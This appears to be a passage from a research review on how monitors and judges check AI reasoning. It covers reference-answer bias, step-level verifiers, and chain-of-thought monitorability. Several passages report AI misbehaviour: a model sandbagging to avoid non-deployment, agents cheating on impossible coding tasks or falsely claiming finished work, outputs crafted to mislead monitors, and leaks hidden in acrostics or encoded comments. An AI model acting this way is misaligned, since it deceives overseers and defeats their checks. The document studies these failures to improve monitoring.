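The researchers replaced the reference in two ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same question set, and a plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. For a question whose answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the plausible swap was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and the random swap was Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. They then paired each reference with candidates that matched it and candidates that didn't.

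Their accuracy score measures agreement with the supplied reference, so a lower score after a swap means that the judge relied more on its own knowledge. The table shows results for SciQ, a set of science questions on which most of the judges resisted strongly:

| Judge | Random swap: original reference | Random swap: wrong reference | Plausible swap: original reference | Plausible swap: wrong reference |
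|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o often overruled the random references, usually by rejecting a false candidate that matched the false reference. They followed the plausible references much more often. GPT-5 followed nearly all references of both kinds.

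The judges' existing beliefs strongly affected whether they followed the reference. They resisted it least on facts that change quickly, where their own knowledge is probably weaker. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own wrong answer as the reference, the judge followed it about as reliably as it followed the original reference.

On SciQ, asking GPT-4o to reason in writing made it more likely to reject a random wrong reference but slightly less likely to reject a plausible one. The gap between its scores with original and wrong references grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points for random swaps and shrank from 22.0 to 17.8 points for plausible ones.

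Lee and colleagues treat this resistance as a failure because the judge's job was to apply the reference, but it would be useful in a monitor meant to check reasoning. Their results also suggest why the physics monitors showed so little resistance. The questions were very hard, so the monitors probably had low confidence in any answer of their own, and the wrong answers were plausible enough for a leading model to have produced them.

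GPT-5 followed wrong references even on science facts that it knew, so weak knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Newer models may be better at doing what a prompt asks, which would make them more reliable when the reference is right but also more likely to follow a wrong one.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) finds strong deference in a more practical task. Its four judges check the values, such as a date or an account number, that an AI agent passes to a software tool. They receive a reference text derived from the full history of the agent's work. The researchers replaced the correct value in that text with a wrong one and changed nothing else, much as Yeadon and colleagues did with the certified answer.

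On two benchmarks whose wrong values came from real models, swapping the correct reference for a wrong one reduced the judges' acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 percentage points and raised their acceptance of wrong values by 20 to 58. Their AUC fell from 0.92–1.00 to 0.43–0.78. At the bottom of that range, a judge was more likely to rate a wrong value above a correct one than the reverse. The judges also reversed judgements they had got right without any reference.

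A reference can outweigh better evidence even when the reference contains no mistakes. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge given both an article and a valid human-written summary had a false-positive rate of 70% when checking other summaries for errors. That rate differed by 39 percentage points from that of a judge given only the article, but by 15 points from that of a judge given only the reference summary. The judge with both seemed to rely mainly on the summary.

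### Answer keys that are wrong by accident

These failures can occur without anyone planting a false answer, because answer keys contain mistakes. The key was wrong for 16 of the 99 physics questions. If a model makes the same mistake as the key, perhaps through a shared misconception or because it memorised the key during training, a monitor given the key sees a wrong answer that matches the model's. If the model solves the problem correctly, the monitor sees a wrong answer that conflicts with the model's correct one.

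A rough calculation suggests how often each would happen. Suppose the key is wrong for 16% of 1,000 questions, and a model answers 65% correctly whether or not the key is right:

| | Model's answer right | Model's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Key right** | 546 | 294 |
| **Key wrong** | 104 | 56 |

The 104 right answers in the bottom row all conflict with the key, so a monitor that trusts the key would look for errors in them. The number of wrong answers that match the key depends on how often the model makes the same mistake as the key. If it does so in a tenth of the 56 wrong answers, about 6 match, and if it does so in half of them, 28 match.

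Even with a key this poor, a match is good evidence that an answer is right, because only about 1% to 5% of matching answers would be wrong. A conflict is much weaker evidence of a mistake, because the model would be right in nearly a quarter of them. Conflicts would cause more trouble overall, but wrong answers that match the key would be harder to notice.

One way to find faulty keys is to look for questions that models consistently get "wrong". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question on which at most one model's answer matched the key, and found two wrong keys among 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam. This method would miss a wrong key if several models gave the same wrong answer. A matching wrong answer could then hide false steps, and finding these errors takes someone who works through the question without relying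 on the key or the models.

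## What makes a monitor check the steps themselves?

Some methods help monitors find errors in traces that reach the right answer. The best evidence is for monitors that check each step for named kinds of error, and for process reward models trained on carefully filtered labels. Hiding the reference answer until the monitor has given a verdict helps it locate errors, but does not clearly improve its performance on flawed traces that reach the right answer.

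### A verdict before the answer

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether a monitor would make better use of a certified answer if it first had to judge the trace without one. After the monitor gave its verdict, the researchers replayed that exchange, revealed the answer as known to be correct, and invited the monitor to keep or revise its verdict. The new prompt again included the warning that a right answer can follow a false step, along with a note that the first false step in a solution with a wrong answer might not be where the monitor had placed it.

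| | No answer | Certified answer | Verdict first, then certified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact localisation | 0.261 | 0.379 | 0.418 |
| Recall on wrong-answer traces | 0.652 | 0.951 | about 0.97 |
| Recall on flawed correct-answer traces | 0.521 | 0.438 | about 0.49 |
| Specificity on clean traces | 0.655 | 0.757 | 0.705 |

(The two approximate figures follow from averages that the paper gives for other groupings of the traces.)

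Localisation was higher than in any other condition. It was also highest on the 19 traces with the clearest labels, at 69%, compared with 63% when the monitors had the certified answer from the start. The researchers did not correct the localisation scores for the monitors looking at the trace twice, so some of this gain may come from the second look.

The monitors showed no such benefit on the flawed traces with correct answers. Their recall on these was between that of the other two conditions, and differed from each by about one trace out of 24. Across all traces with correct answers, their balanced accuracy was about 0.60, much the same as in the other two conditions.

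The monitors reviewed the traces they had previously passed again after seeing the answer. They flagged 93.8% of those with wrong answers, but only 18.0% of those with correct answers and flawed reasoning. Even the 18.0% may overstate the effect of the answer, since models often change a judgement simply because someone asks again.

To measure that tendency, Yeadon and colleagues ran a control in which the monitor reconsidered its verdict without seeing the answer. They used it to correct the rate at which monitors withdrew flags:

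- net withdrawal = share of flags withdrawn after seeing the answer − share withdrawn after only being asked to reconsider

Net withdrawal of flags was 0.414 on clean traces, where withdrawing a flag is right, and 0.189 on flawed traces with correct answers, where it is a mistake. Access to the answer therefore led monitors to withdraw both false alarms and correct flags, but false alarms at a higher rate.

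Monitors differed a lot in how selective they were. Gemini 3.1 Pro separated the two kinds of trace fairly well, while Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B withdrew flags at about the same rate on both. Monitors that did better without the answer tended to be more selective (rank correlation 0.64), but eight monitors are too few to establish a trend.

An evaluator assessing the reasoning could keep the monitor's first verdict and have a program compare the final answers. This catches wrong answers without letting the monitor retract a correct flag. Yeadon and colleagues tested false certified answers only in the prompt that supplies the answer from the start, so it is unknown whether committing to a verdict first would protect a monitor from them.

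### One step at a time

A monitor can't be swayed by a conclusion it hasn't seen, so in another condition Yeadon and colleagues showed each monitor only the problem and the trace up to one step, and asked whether that step introduced the first error. They repeated this for every step. They counted a trace as flagged if the monitor flagged any step, and took the earliest flagged step as the predicted location of the first error.

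The monitors did slightly worse this way than when they saw the whole trace. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.637 to 0.614, and localisation fell from 0.261 to 0.196.

One disadvantage is that every step is another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly objects to a sound step with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, then for a clean trace of n steps:

- P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

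With f = 5%, this is 40% for ten steps and 64% for twenty. False alarms also spoil localisation, because an objection to an earlier sound step replaces the correct one. If the first error is at step k and the monitor detects it with probability d, then:

- P(right step) = (1 − f)ᵏ⁻¹ × d

A monitor with f = 5% and d = 60% would correctly locate an error at step 6 only 46% of the time.

The false alarms in this condition come mainly from weak monitors. Fable 5 passed 96.7% of clean traces, while DeepSeek V4 Flash passed only 17.8%. If every trace had ten steps, these results would correspond to false-alarm rates of about 0.3% and 16% per step.

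The average score fell mainly because the monitors missed more real errors, not because false alarms accumulated. The reported figures imply that average sensitivity fell from about 0.62 for whole traces to 0.58 for individual steps, while specificity stayed almost the same, at about 0.65. The monitors must have flagged individual steps rarely enough to offset the extra chances for a false alarm.

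This result doesn't show how much the monitors normally rely on the final answer, because the condition changed several things at once. It hid the later steps along with the answer, and a later contradiction can help a reader notice an earlier mistake. It also split the trace into pieces and had the monitor judge each one separately, with instructions to assume that earlier steps had already been checked. A cleaner test would show the whole trace with only the final answer removed. Yeadon and colleagues report only overall averages for this condition, so its effect on flawed traces that reach the correct answer remains unclear.

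### Checking each step against its premises

Guo and colleagues also split solutions into steps, but got better results. Their verifier checks whether each step follows from the problem and the steps before it, and rejects the solution if any step fails. In the |x| example, x = −5 follows from 2x = −10, but 2x = −10 doesn't follow from 2x − 4 = 6, so the verifier should reject the solution whatever its final answer is.

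The prompt also tells the verifier to look for guessing, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities and other logical fallacies. It leaves out calculation errors, which Guo and colleagues expect other software to handle. The verifier can see later steps as context but must judge the current step only by what came before it.

They tested the two parts of this method separately on 204 solutions to competition problems. The table gives the standard F1 score for detecting flawed solutions:

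| Model | Whole solution | Step by step | Whole solution, with error list | Step by step, with error list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

On average, the error list added about 10 points and checking step by step added about 5. With both, and at about a tenth of the cost, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 83.3 when it simply judged whole solutions.

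These scores are less impressive than they look because most of the solutions are flawed. A monitor that rejected every solution would have an F1 of at least 74 over the whole set. It would score perfectly on the 62 solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, since the reported figures imply that all of them are flawed. A method could therefore raise its score just by making a model reject more solutions.

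The 56 solutions to OpenMathReasoning problems allow a fairer test. Of these, 30 are sound and 26 are flawed, and 22 of the flawed ones reach the right answer. The following counts can be worked out from the F1 scores:

| Model | Whole solution: flawed caught (of 26) | Whole solution: false alarms (of 30) | Full verifier: flawed caught (of 26) | Full verifier: false alarms (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
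| QwQ-32B | 7 | 4 | 15 | 10 |
| o1-mini | 9 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8 | 6 | 20 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 9 | 22 | 10 |

Only four of the flawed solutions have wrong answers, too few to account for the improvement. Even if the full verifier caught all four and the simpler prompt caught none, every model must have caught more of the flawed solutions with correct answers when it used the full verifier. QwQ-32B also raised many more false alarms, but the other three models raised few or no extra ones.

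This is good evidence that a better procedure can help a monitor catch bad reasoning behind a right answer, although 22 solutions is a small sample. The error list may also fit this test unusually well, because it uses the annotators' own categories, and guessing and logical fallacies make up about 94% of the labelled flaws. A monitor might gain less from the list when the errors are ordinary false statements, as in the physics traces.

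Two differences from the physics experiment may explain why splitting solutions into steps helped here. Guo and colleagues' verifier had access to later steps, and the solutions averaged only about five steps, so false alarms had less chance to accumulate.

### Rubrics instead of bare answers

A rubric can list what a sound solution has to contain. For the |x| question, it might require the solver to add 4 to both sides, find that x = 5 and then take the absolute value. The trace with 2x = −10 would fail the first requirement even though its final answer is right.

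Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each mathematics problem, based on the kinds of flaws they had found in solutions with correct answers. A rubric might require the solver to check that a divisor isn't zero, or to prove a general rule instead of testing a few examples. They instructed the model to write criteria that would also accept valid methods different from the reference solution.

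They then trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to score solutions from 0 to 10 using these rubrics. They compared it with two other ways of detecting right answers with flawed reasoning:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, a process reward model | 0.381 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted with a list of flaws | 0.549 |
| Rubric-based model | 0.693 |

This test measures how well models detect flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer, and the rubric-based model did clearly best. It was still far from reliable, since 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks had flawed reasoning. The researchers chose the cut-off score that worked best on this same test, so the result may be slightly optimistic.

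Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gain comes from the rubrics and how much from having a strong teacher. The rubric-based model learned from Gemini's scores, while the prompted Qwen3-4B had no such training. A direct comparison would require Gemini to score the same solutions without rubrics, and they considered that too expensive.

The researchers also used the rubric-based scores as rewards to train a model to solve problems. Compared with a model rewarded only for right answers, it produced fewer miracle steps in solutions with right answers (50 instead of 175) and fewer unchecked preconditions (113 instead of 232). But it made more errors that didn't affect the answer (118 instead of 67). The researchers attribute this to longer derivations, which leave more room for small mistakes. The rubrics seem to have reduced missing justifications more than false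 statements, so a monitor that checks only for false statements could detect less improvement.

Fuller references also worked better in the proof-grading studies described earlier, but those studies don't measure how they affect the grading of right answers reached by invalid steps. A rubric also has to be correct, so Mang and colleagues dropped problems where Gemini's own solution disagreed with the reference answer. This limits their method to problems the rubric writer can solve.

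### Training on better step labels

Process reward models often learn from labels that reflect whether a step leads to the right answer, so many of them miss harmless-looking errors. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by labelling each solution twice, once with Monte Carlo estimation and once with a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, that judged the steps directly. They kept a solution for training only if both methods agreed on where the error was.

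In the |x| trace, Monte Carlo estimation would probably label 2x = −10 correct, but a language model labels it false when it checks the algebra. Because the two labels disagree, the filter removes the trace from the training data. This prevents training from rewarding the false step, though it doesn't give the model being trained a corrected example to learn from.

In one test, only about 40% of 860,000 solutions passed the filter. A model trained on these solutions was much better at finding errors in ProcessBench than one trained on the Monte Carlo labels for all 860,000, and about as good as one trained on the language model's labels for all of them.

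Zhang and colleagues used the same method for their final models. Separating the ProcessBench results by final answer gives these shares of errors located:

| | 7B model, wrong answer | 7B model, right answer | 72B model, wrong answer | 72B model, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68% | 68% | 74% | 77% |
| OlympiadBench | 58% | 48% | 70% | 63% |
| Omni-MATH | 55% | 56% | 65% | 64% |

The models located errors about equally often whether the final answer was right or wrong, except on OlympiadBench, where they did somewhat worse when the answer was right. But the model trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels located at most half as many errors when the answer was right. Filtering probably explains much of the difference between these models, although their training solutions also differed.

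To correct overcrediting, the tendency to accept false steps, Agrawal and colleagues trained a model on pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution, one correct and one incorrect. If r is the score that the model gives to a step, the training loss for each pair is:

- loss = −log σ(r(correct step) − r(incorrect step))

The loss falls as the correct step's score rises above the incorrect one's. Giving every step a high score therefore doesn't help.

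The researchers made more pairs without more human labels by using a later step from a solution as an incorrect next step. In the |x| example, "x = 5" might appear right after the question, where it is true but nothing yet supports it. Training on these pairs could teach a model to notice missing steps, which many monitors overlook.

The change made the model stricter. On PRMBench, it accepted fewer incorrect steps but rejected 12.7% of correct ones, up from 4.3%. On ProcessBench, it located more errors but also raised more false alarms. For OlympiadBench problems, its accuracy rose from 54.6% to 58.5% on flawed solutions but fell from 85.5% to 72.6% on clean ones. The average F1 over the four problem sets didn't improve. The paper doesn't separate flawed solutions by their final answers, so it has no direct evidence about the ones with right answers.

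Verifiers that write out their checks before scoring a step also seem to be stricter. Agrawal and colleagues report these results on PRMBench:

| Model | Writes out its checks | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | No | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| Agrawal and colleagues' model | No | 87.3% | 52.9% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | Yes | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GenPRM-7B | Yes | 52.3% | 73.9% |

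Writing out a check lets a verifier redo the algebra instead of relying on an overall impression, and gives a person something to inspect. But the table doesn't show that writing causes better verification. The models were trained differently, and Agrawal and colleagues' model did slightly better than ThinkPRM-7B on both measures without writing anything. A written criticism can also be false, as happened with Shao and colleagues' proof verifier.

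The model of Gan and colleagues also learns differently from right answers because it includes break and repair probabilities. In ordinary training on final answers, a right answer implies that every step was sound. In their model, training on a right answer can either lower the estimated chance that a step introduced an error or raise the estimated chance that a later step repaired it, so the model doesn't have to treat every earlier step as true.

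This suits training meant to produce a sound final argument, but it is a poor match for tests in which the monitor must identify the first false step. Eight of the 24 flawed physics traces with correct answers contain errors that were exploratory or later repaired, so a monitor that reported only unresolved errors would probably pass many of them.

### Formal proof checking

A proof assistant such as Lean offers a much stronger check. Someone writes the premises and each inference in a formal language, and a small program accepts an inference only if it follows by the rules of logic, even when the conclusion is true. It would also reject a step that divides both sides of an equation by x unless the solver had first shown that x isn't zero.

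The guarantee covers the formal text, so it applies to the original trace only if the translation is accurate. Suppose a translator turns the |x| trace into a single statement:

- if 2x − 4 = 6, then |x| = 5

This statement is true, and Lean can verify a proof of it. But that proof would go through x = 5, not x = −5, and would therefore confirm the answer while leaving the trace's argument unchecked. To test the argument, the translator has to include each step as written:

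- if 2x − 4 = 6, then 2x = −10
- if 2x = −10, then x = −5
- if x = −5, then |x| = 5

Lean would accept proofs of the last two statements, but nobody could prove the first.

A language model doing the translation could still hide the error by writing 2x = 10 instead. This is a realistic risk because some models alter a solution's steps when they have the answer. Formal definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0 unless the translator specifies integers or another suitable type. Someone therefore has to compare the formal version with the original, which requires some of the judgement that formal checking was meant to replace.

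When software fails to prove a step, the step may be false, or it may be true but too difficult for the software to prove. The solver may also have left out a routine derivation. A careful system would therefore report each step as proved, disproved or undecided. Treating every undecided step as an error would produce many false alarms on solutions written for people.

Physics adds a difficulty because many mistakes lie in the premises. The wave example falsely assumes that the wavelength stays fixed. If a translator entered that assumption as a premise, Lean could verify everything that followed from it. Detecting the error would take a formal account of the physical situation, or a physicist who recognises that the premise is wrong.

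Formal proofs can also help train ordinary monitors, as in *LeanPRM*. The resulting verifier can read solutions that nobody has translated into Lean, but its verdicts are predictions and lack Lean's guarantee.

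## Do these results carry over to monitoring for misbehaviour?

The results can guide how we test monitors for misbehaviour, but the detection rates do not carry over. Suppose a coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks by itself, reports that all the tests now pass. It may have repaired the program, or it may have cheated by rewriting the tests. A monitor that looks only at the test results would miss the cheating, just as one that looks only at the correct answer, |x| = 5, misses the flawed step, 2x = −10.

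### Mistakes and intentions

Misbehaviour usually involves a choice rather than a mistake, which is what a false step is. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave a model a cybersecurity question and told it that it would not be deployed if it turned out to have advanced knowledge of the subject. In one chain of thought, the model worked out which option to avoid and wrote "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." Every factual statement in a trace like this could be true, so a monitor looking for the first false step might find nothing. If a model got the question wrong through ignorance, its reasoning would contain a false step but no bad intention.

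This difference can make misbehaviour easier to detect than a reasoning error. A monitor can understand an open admission without knowing any cybersecurity, but it needs some physics to find a wrong sign in a derivation. However, a model may not write down why it did something. The error-detection tests avoided this problem because labellers had found each error in the text, so a good enough reader could find it too.

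Another difference is that most errors in the flawed physics traces with correct answers were harmless, whereas a model that rewrites a test so that its program passes could leave a broken program in use. So low recall on those flawed traces doesn't imply that monitors would miss serious misconduct.

These results aren't reassuring about monitoring for misbehaviour either, because nobody wrote the errors to escape a reader's notice. The circular solutions that Sun and colleagues used come closest, since a model wrote them to sound confident. Most graders caught them, but the solutions were to school and competition problems that the graders could solve themselves. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that biased reasoning or rationalisation in a trace can mislead a monitor even when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

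### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether they are harmful. Monitorability depends on both the agent and the monitor. If an agent reasons in French and the monitor can't read French, the agent is unmonitorable for that monitor, however complete its reasoning is. The definition requires the reasoning to be informative about the property, but not necessarily faithful.

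OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the suite as 13 evaluations with 24 environments. Some of the evaluations, called outcome-property evaluations, label the agent's behaviour directly. For example, Guan and colleagues set coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, such as ones with unachievable time limits. If the tests pass, the agent must have cheated. The monitor has to predict whether the agent cheated.

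Intervention evaluations change something in the prompt and check whether the agent's behaviour changes. In one, the prompt for a medical case either includes or omits the patient's self-diagnosis, and the monitor has to say whether the self-diagnosis influenced the agent. The researchers tell the monitor that both versions included it, so the monitor can't use the prompt as a clue.

Process evaluations use problems with few known routes to the answer. One question gives the distance a muon, a short-lived particle, travels before it decays and asks for its speed. Experts listed three acceptable routes, one using the Lorentz factor from special relativity. The researchers keep only correct answers, and the monitor looks for evidence that the agent took one of the listed routes.

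The monitor sees one of three selections of text:

- the chain of thought, without tool calls, tool results or the final answer
- the tool calls, tool results and final answer, without the chain of thought
- everything

The score combines sensitivity and specificity:

- g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags at random scores at most 0.25. Like balanced accuracy, the score doesn't depend on how often the agent misbehaves, so researchers can use it to compare agents that misbehave at different rates. However, it doesn't show what share of flags would be correct when misbehaviour is rare.

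The score also doesn't show what the monitor relied on. On the physics traces, the program that compares only final answers would have a g-mean² of 0.776, higher than the 0.698 Fable 5 scored without a reference answer.

Intervention evaluations need a different measure of sensitivity because nobody can tell which individual answers the intervention caused. In an example from Guan and colleagues, an agent answers a four-option question. Without a hint, it guesses at random and picks each option 25% of the time. With a hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks the hinted option 85% of the time. The hint raises the rate by 60 percentage points, so it must cause at least 60/85, or 71%, of the answers that choose the hinted option. To calculate sensitivity, Guan and colleagues divide the share of those answers that the monitor flags by this minimum and cap the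 result at 1.

In this example, the hint actually caused 80/85, or 94%, of the hinted answers. A monitor that flagged 71% of them would get the maximum score but miss at least a quarter of the answers the hint caused. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) similarly argues that a rise in this measure doesn't necessarily mean better detection of outcomes the intervention caused.

Process evaluations have a different gap, because wrong answers can't serve as negative examples. An agent can take a valid route and still get the wrong answer because of an arithmetic mistake. Guan and colleagues therefore set specificity to 1 and scored only sensitivity. A monitor that always answered yes would get a perfect score, so they checked their monitors separately on handmade examples where the right verdict is no.

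### Reading the reasoning or reading the results

As the monitor, GPT-5 Thinking did substantially better in almost every setting when it read only the chain of thought than when it read only actions and final answers. It generally did best when it read everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a partial exception among the monitored agents, because its actions and answers were relatively informative and its chains of thought were the least informative of any model tested.

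A monitor that sees only the chain of thought has no final answer or test results to judge by, so it must be using something in the reasoning. That is more encouraging than the physics results. However, chains of thought often state the answer they lead to, so the outcome isn't fully hidden. The monitor also mostly has to notice that the agent mentions a hint, a theorem or a cheat, which it can do without checking whether any step follows from the one before.

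Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Scores were very low on a task where the agent judges who was in the wrong in a personal story and may side with the user. Guan and colleagues also found real misses on tasks the agent couldn't complete because its tools failed or information was missing. To misbehave, the agent only had to falsely claim it had done the work, which probably takes no written reasoning. In the other outcome-property evaluations, the misses they examined seemed to come from wrong labels, and low scores came mainly from false alarms.

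Guan and colleagues report that, in a small number of cases during training, an agent's final response misled the monitor with text that seemed designed to score well with a reward model. They give no rate, but these cases suggest that an output can mislead a monitor about the process behind it, as a matching wrong answer did in the physics experiment. They used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have been better at interpreting the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

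### Lower scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from the same suite, with Sol as the monitor. Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths when the monitor read only the chain of thought, and also when it read everything, but higher when it read only actions and answers.

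Most of the drop came from shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty. On several tasks, including the impossible coding tasks, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. At short lengths, Astra still did worse on the coding tasks, partly because it often described a cheat as ordinary code modularisation, whereas Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint.

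The gap remained at all lengths in the evaluation with the patient's opinion. Adding the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale. In the original design, the patient's diagnosis is always correct, so the influence leads towards a right answer. The rationale might also be medically sound, and a monitor looking for false steps would then miss the influence.

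The higher scores for actions and answers are only partly good news, because a monitorability score doesn't measure how honest an agent is. Astra's answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's. But in a test that gave both models a hidden side task of leaking confidential figures, Astra usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol hid them more subtly, for instance in acrostics. Astra scored better because it hid the leak badly, and OpenAI notes that Astra intended to hide it no less than Sol did.

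OpenAI says its concerns about monitor evasion are based largely on tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than Sol. However, the lower scores above come from the standard suite, which doesn't instruct the model to evade monitoring.

### When the reason isn't in the text

Monitors do better when an agent has to write out its reasoning to misbehave. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tests whether a monitor can tell that a nudge in the prompt changed a model's behaviour. In one setting, the monitor detected only 12% of the changes. The rate rose to 51% when the model had to work through several linked facts to act on the nudge, because those steps then appeared in its chain of thought. In another setting, the monitor detected 93% without this added requirement,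 so no single rate describes how well monitoring works.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows that monitors can miss misbehaviour even on tasks where the model needs its chain of thought. It also notes that Guan and colleagues didn't measure whether their agents needed theirs. Measuring this matters more as models improve, because OpenAI found that Astra can do far more than earlier models without any written reasoning.

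Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested whether monitors can tell that a model relied on a hint, in mathematics and in question answering. Detection depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words or in hidden internal states. One relevant feature of the task was whether the correct answer constrains the reasoning that can support it. Results from mathematics and physics may therefore not generalise, because a right answer in those fields usually limits the arguments that lead to it. A model can probably find a plausible case for a moral or medical judgement, whatever led it to that judgement.

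MonitorBench extends this testing to more tasks and to conditions in which the model tries to conceal its reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* applies MonitorBench to two small models that pass text through the same layers several times before writing each word. In the standard condition, monitors given only the models' actions scored between 62% and 81% on a task with a knowledge cue, but below 7% on health and safety tasks. They did much worse overall than monitors that could read the chain of thought.

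The chain of thought may leave out what the model has already concluded. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a monitor that read the reasoning so far with a probe that predicted the final answer from the model's activations. On easy recall questions, the probe could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer near the start, long before the monitor could. On hard science questions, the two improved at almost the same rate. Unlike many tests of monitors, this study let the monitor reply that the text didn't yet indicate an answer, which discouraged it from solving the question itself.

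*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict from an agent's reasoning that it will leak a secret, with everything hidden from the point where the secret appears. One monitor had an AUC of 0.60 and the other, GPT-5-nano, had 0.36, which is worse than chance. A probe on the agent's activations over the same reasoning reached 0.93. The paper concludes that the monitors miss a signal that is present in the reasoning. But activations can contain information that the words don't, and the researchers trained the probe for this task, so even a better monitor that reads only the text might not do as well.

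*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (ICML 2026) collects nine tasks where the chain of thought omits or misrepresents what drove the model's behaviour. Leading models with optimised prompts often did no better than chance on these tasks, and neither did human reviewers. No alternative method was best on every task, but a combination of methods beat the human baseline on six of seven tasks. The results show that careful reading can't make up for missing information, but they don't show how often reading fails in general, because the researchers chose tasks where it does.

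An incriminating chain of thought is therefore more informative than an innocent-looking one. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) similarly concludes that chains of thought are better for flagging unreliable answers than for certifying answers as correct or well justified.

### Evidence about the trace and evidence about the monitor

A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, using analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. A jury of three OpenAI models received the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer, then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect.

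For analyses by DeepSeek-14B, the jury's accuracy was 0.42, below the 0.53 it would have got by always answering "correct". Across three analysed models, it identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses. One analysis it accepted was that hidden null characters could make a program copy more text than it had room for. This is wrong because all the functions involved stop at the same null character, so no overflow occurs. When the researchers required quoted evidence from the code, the jury called almost nothing correct.

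A human expert with the same information agreed moderately with the existing human labels, so the task was hard but not impossible. Removing one internal signal associated with identifying a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random signals. This is fairly weak evidence that the written reasoning reflected the model's internal computation, but the main point doesn't depend on it. A monitor's failure doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful, because the monitor may have judged it badly.

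Their other experiment shows that success can be just as hard to interpret. They edited multiple-choice questions to claim, falsely, that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. A GPT-5.4 monitor that was given the correct answers distinguished the 11 cases where the model had switched to that option from 11 where it hadn't. But the model's answer was wrong only in the cases where it had switched, so a rule based on the final answer alone also classified all 22 correctly. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model failed, so the faithfulness of its reasoning remained unverified.

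Li, Ma and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state which property they claim to have shown, what the monitor saw, and which links between the model, its reasoning, its output and the monitor they tested and which they assumed.

### What a test has to separate

The physics study suggests two checks for any test of misbehaviour monitoring, and few evaluations pass both. The first is whether the monitor knows the outcome, and the second is whether the test reports results separately for cases where the outcome looks acceptable.

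| Evaluation | What the monitor knows about the outcome | Separate results for acceptable-looking outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues, physics errors | Sees the trace's answer; reference answer withheld, unverified or certified | Yes |
| Guan and colleagues, process | Final answer hidden or shown | All answers are right, but without natural negative examples |
| Guan and colleagues, impossible coding tasks | Test results hidden or shown | All cheating runs pass the tests, but no honest run does |
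| Guan and colleagues, interventions | Final answer hidden or shown | By task, not by whether the answer is right |
| Li, Ma and colleagues, security | Reference answer given | No |
| Li, Ma and colleagues, expert hints | Correct answer given | No, because every influenced answer is wrong |

The impossible coding tasks are the closest match to the flawed correct-answer traces, since the cheating produces a result that looks good. But if the tasks are known to be impossible, a program could detect every cheat from the test results. Adding similar tasks that an honest agent can solve would fix this, because both honest work and cheating could then pass the tests. Researchers could report recall on the cheats and specificity on the honest passes, and compare monitors given the test results with monitors that aren't.

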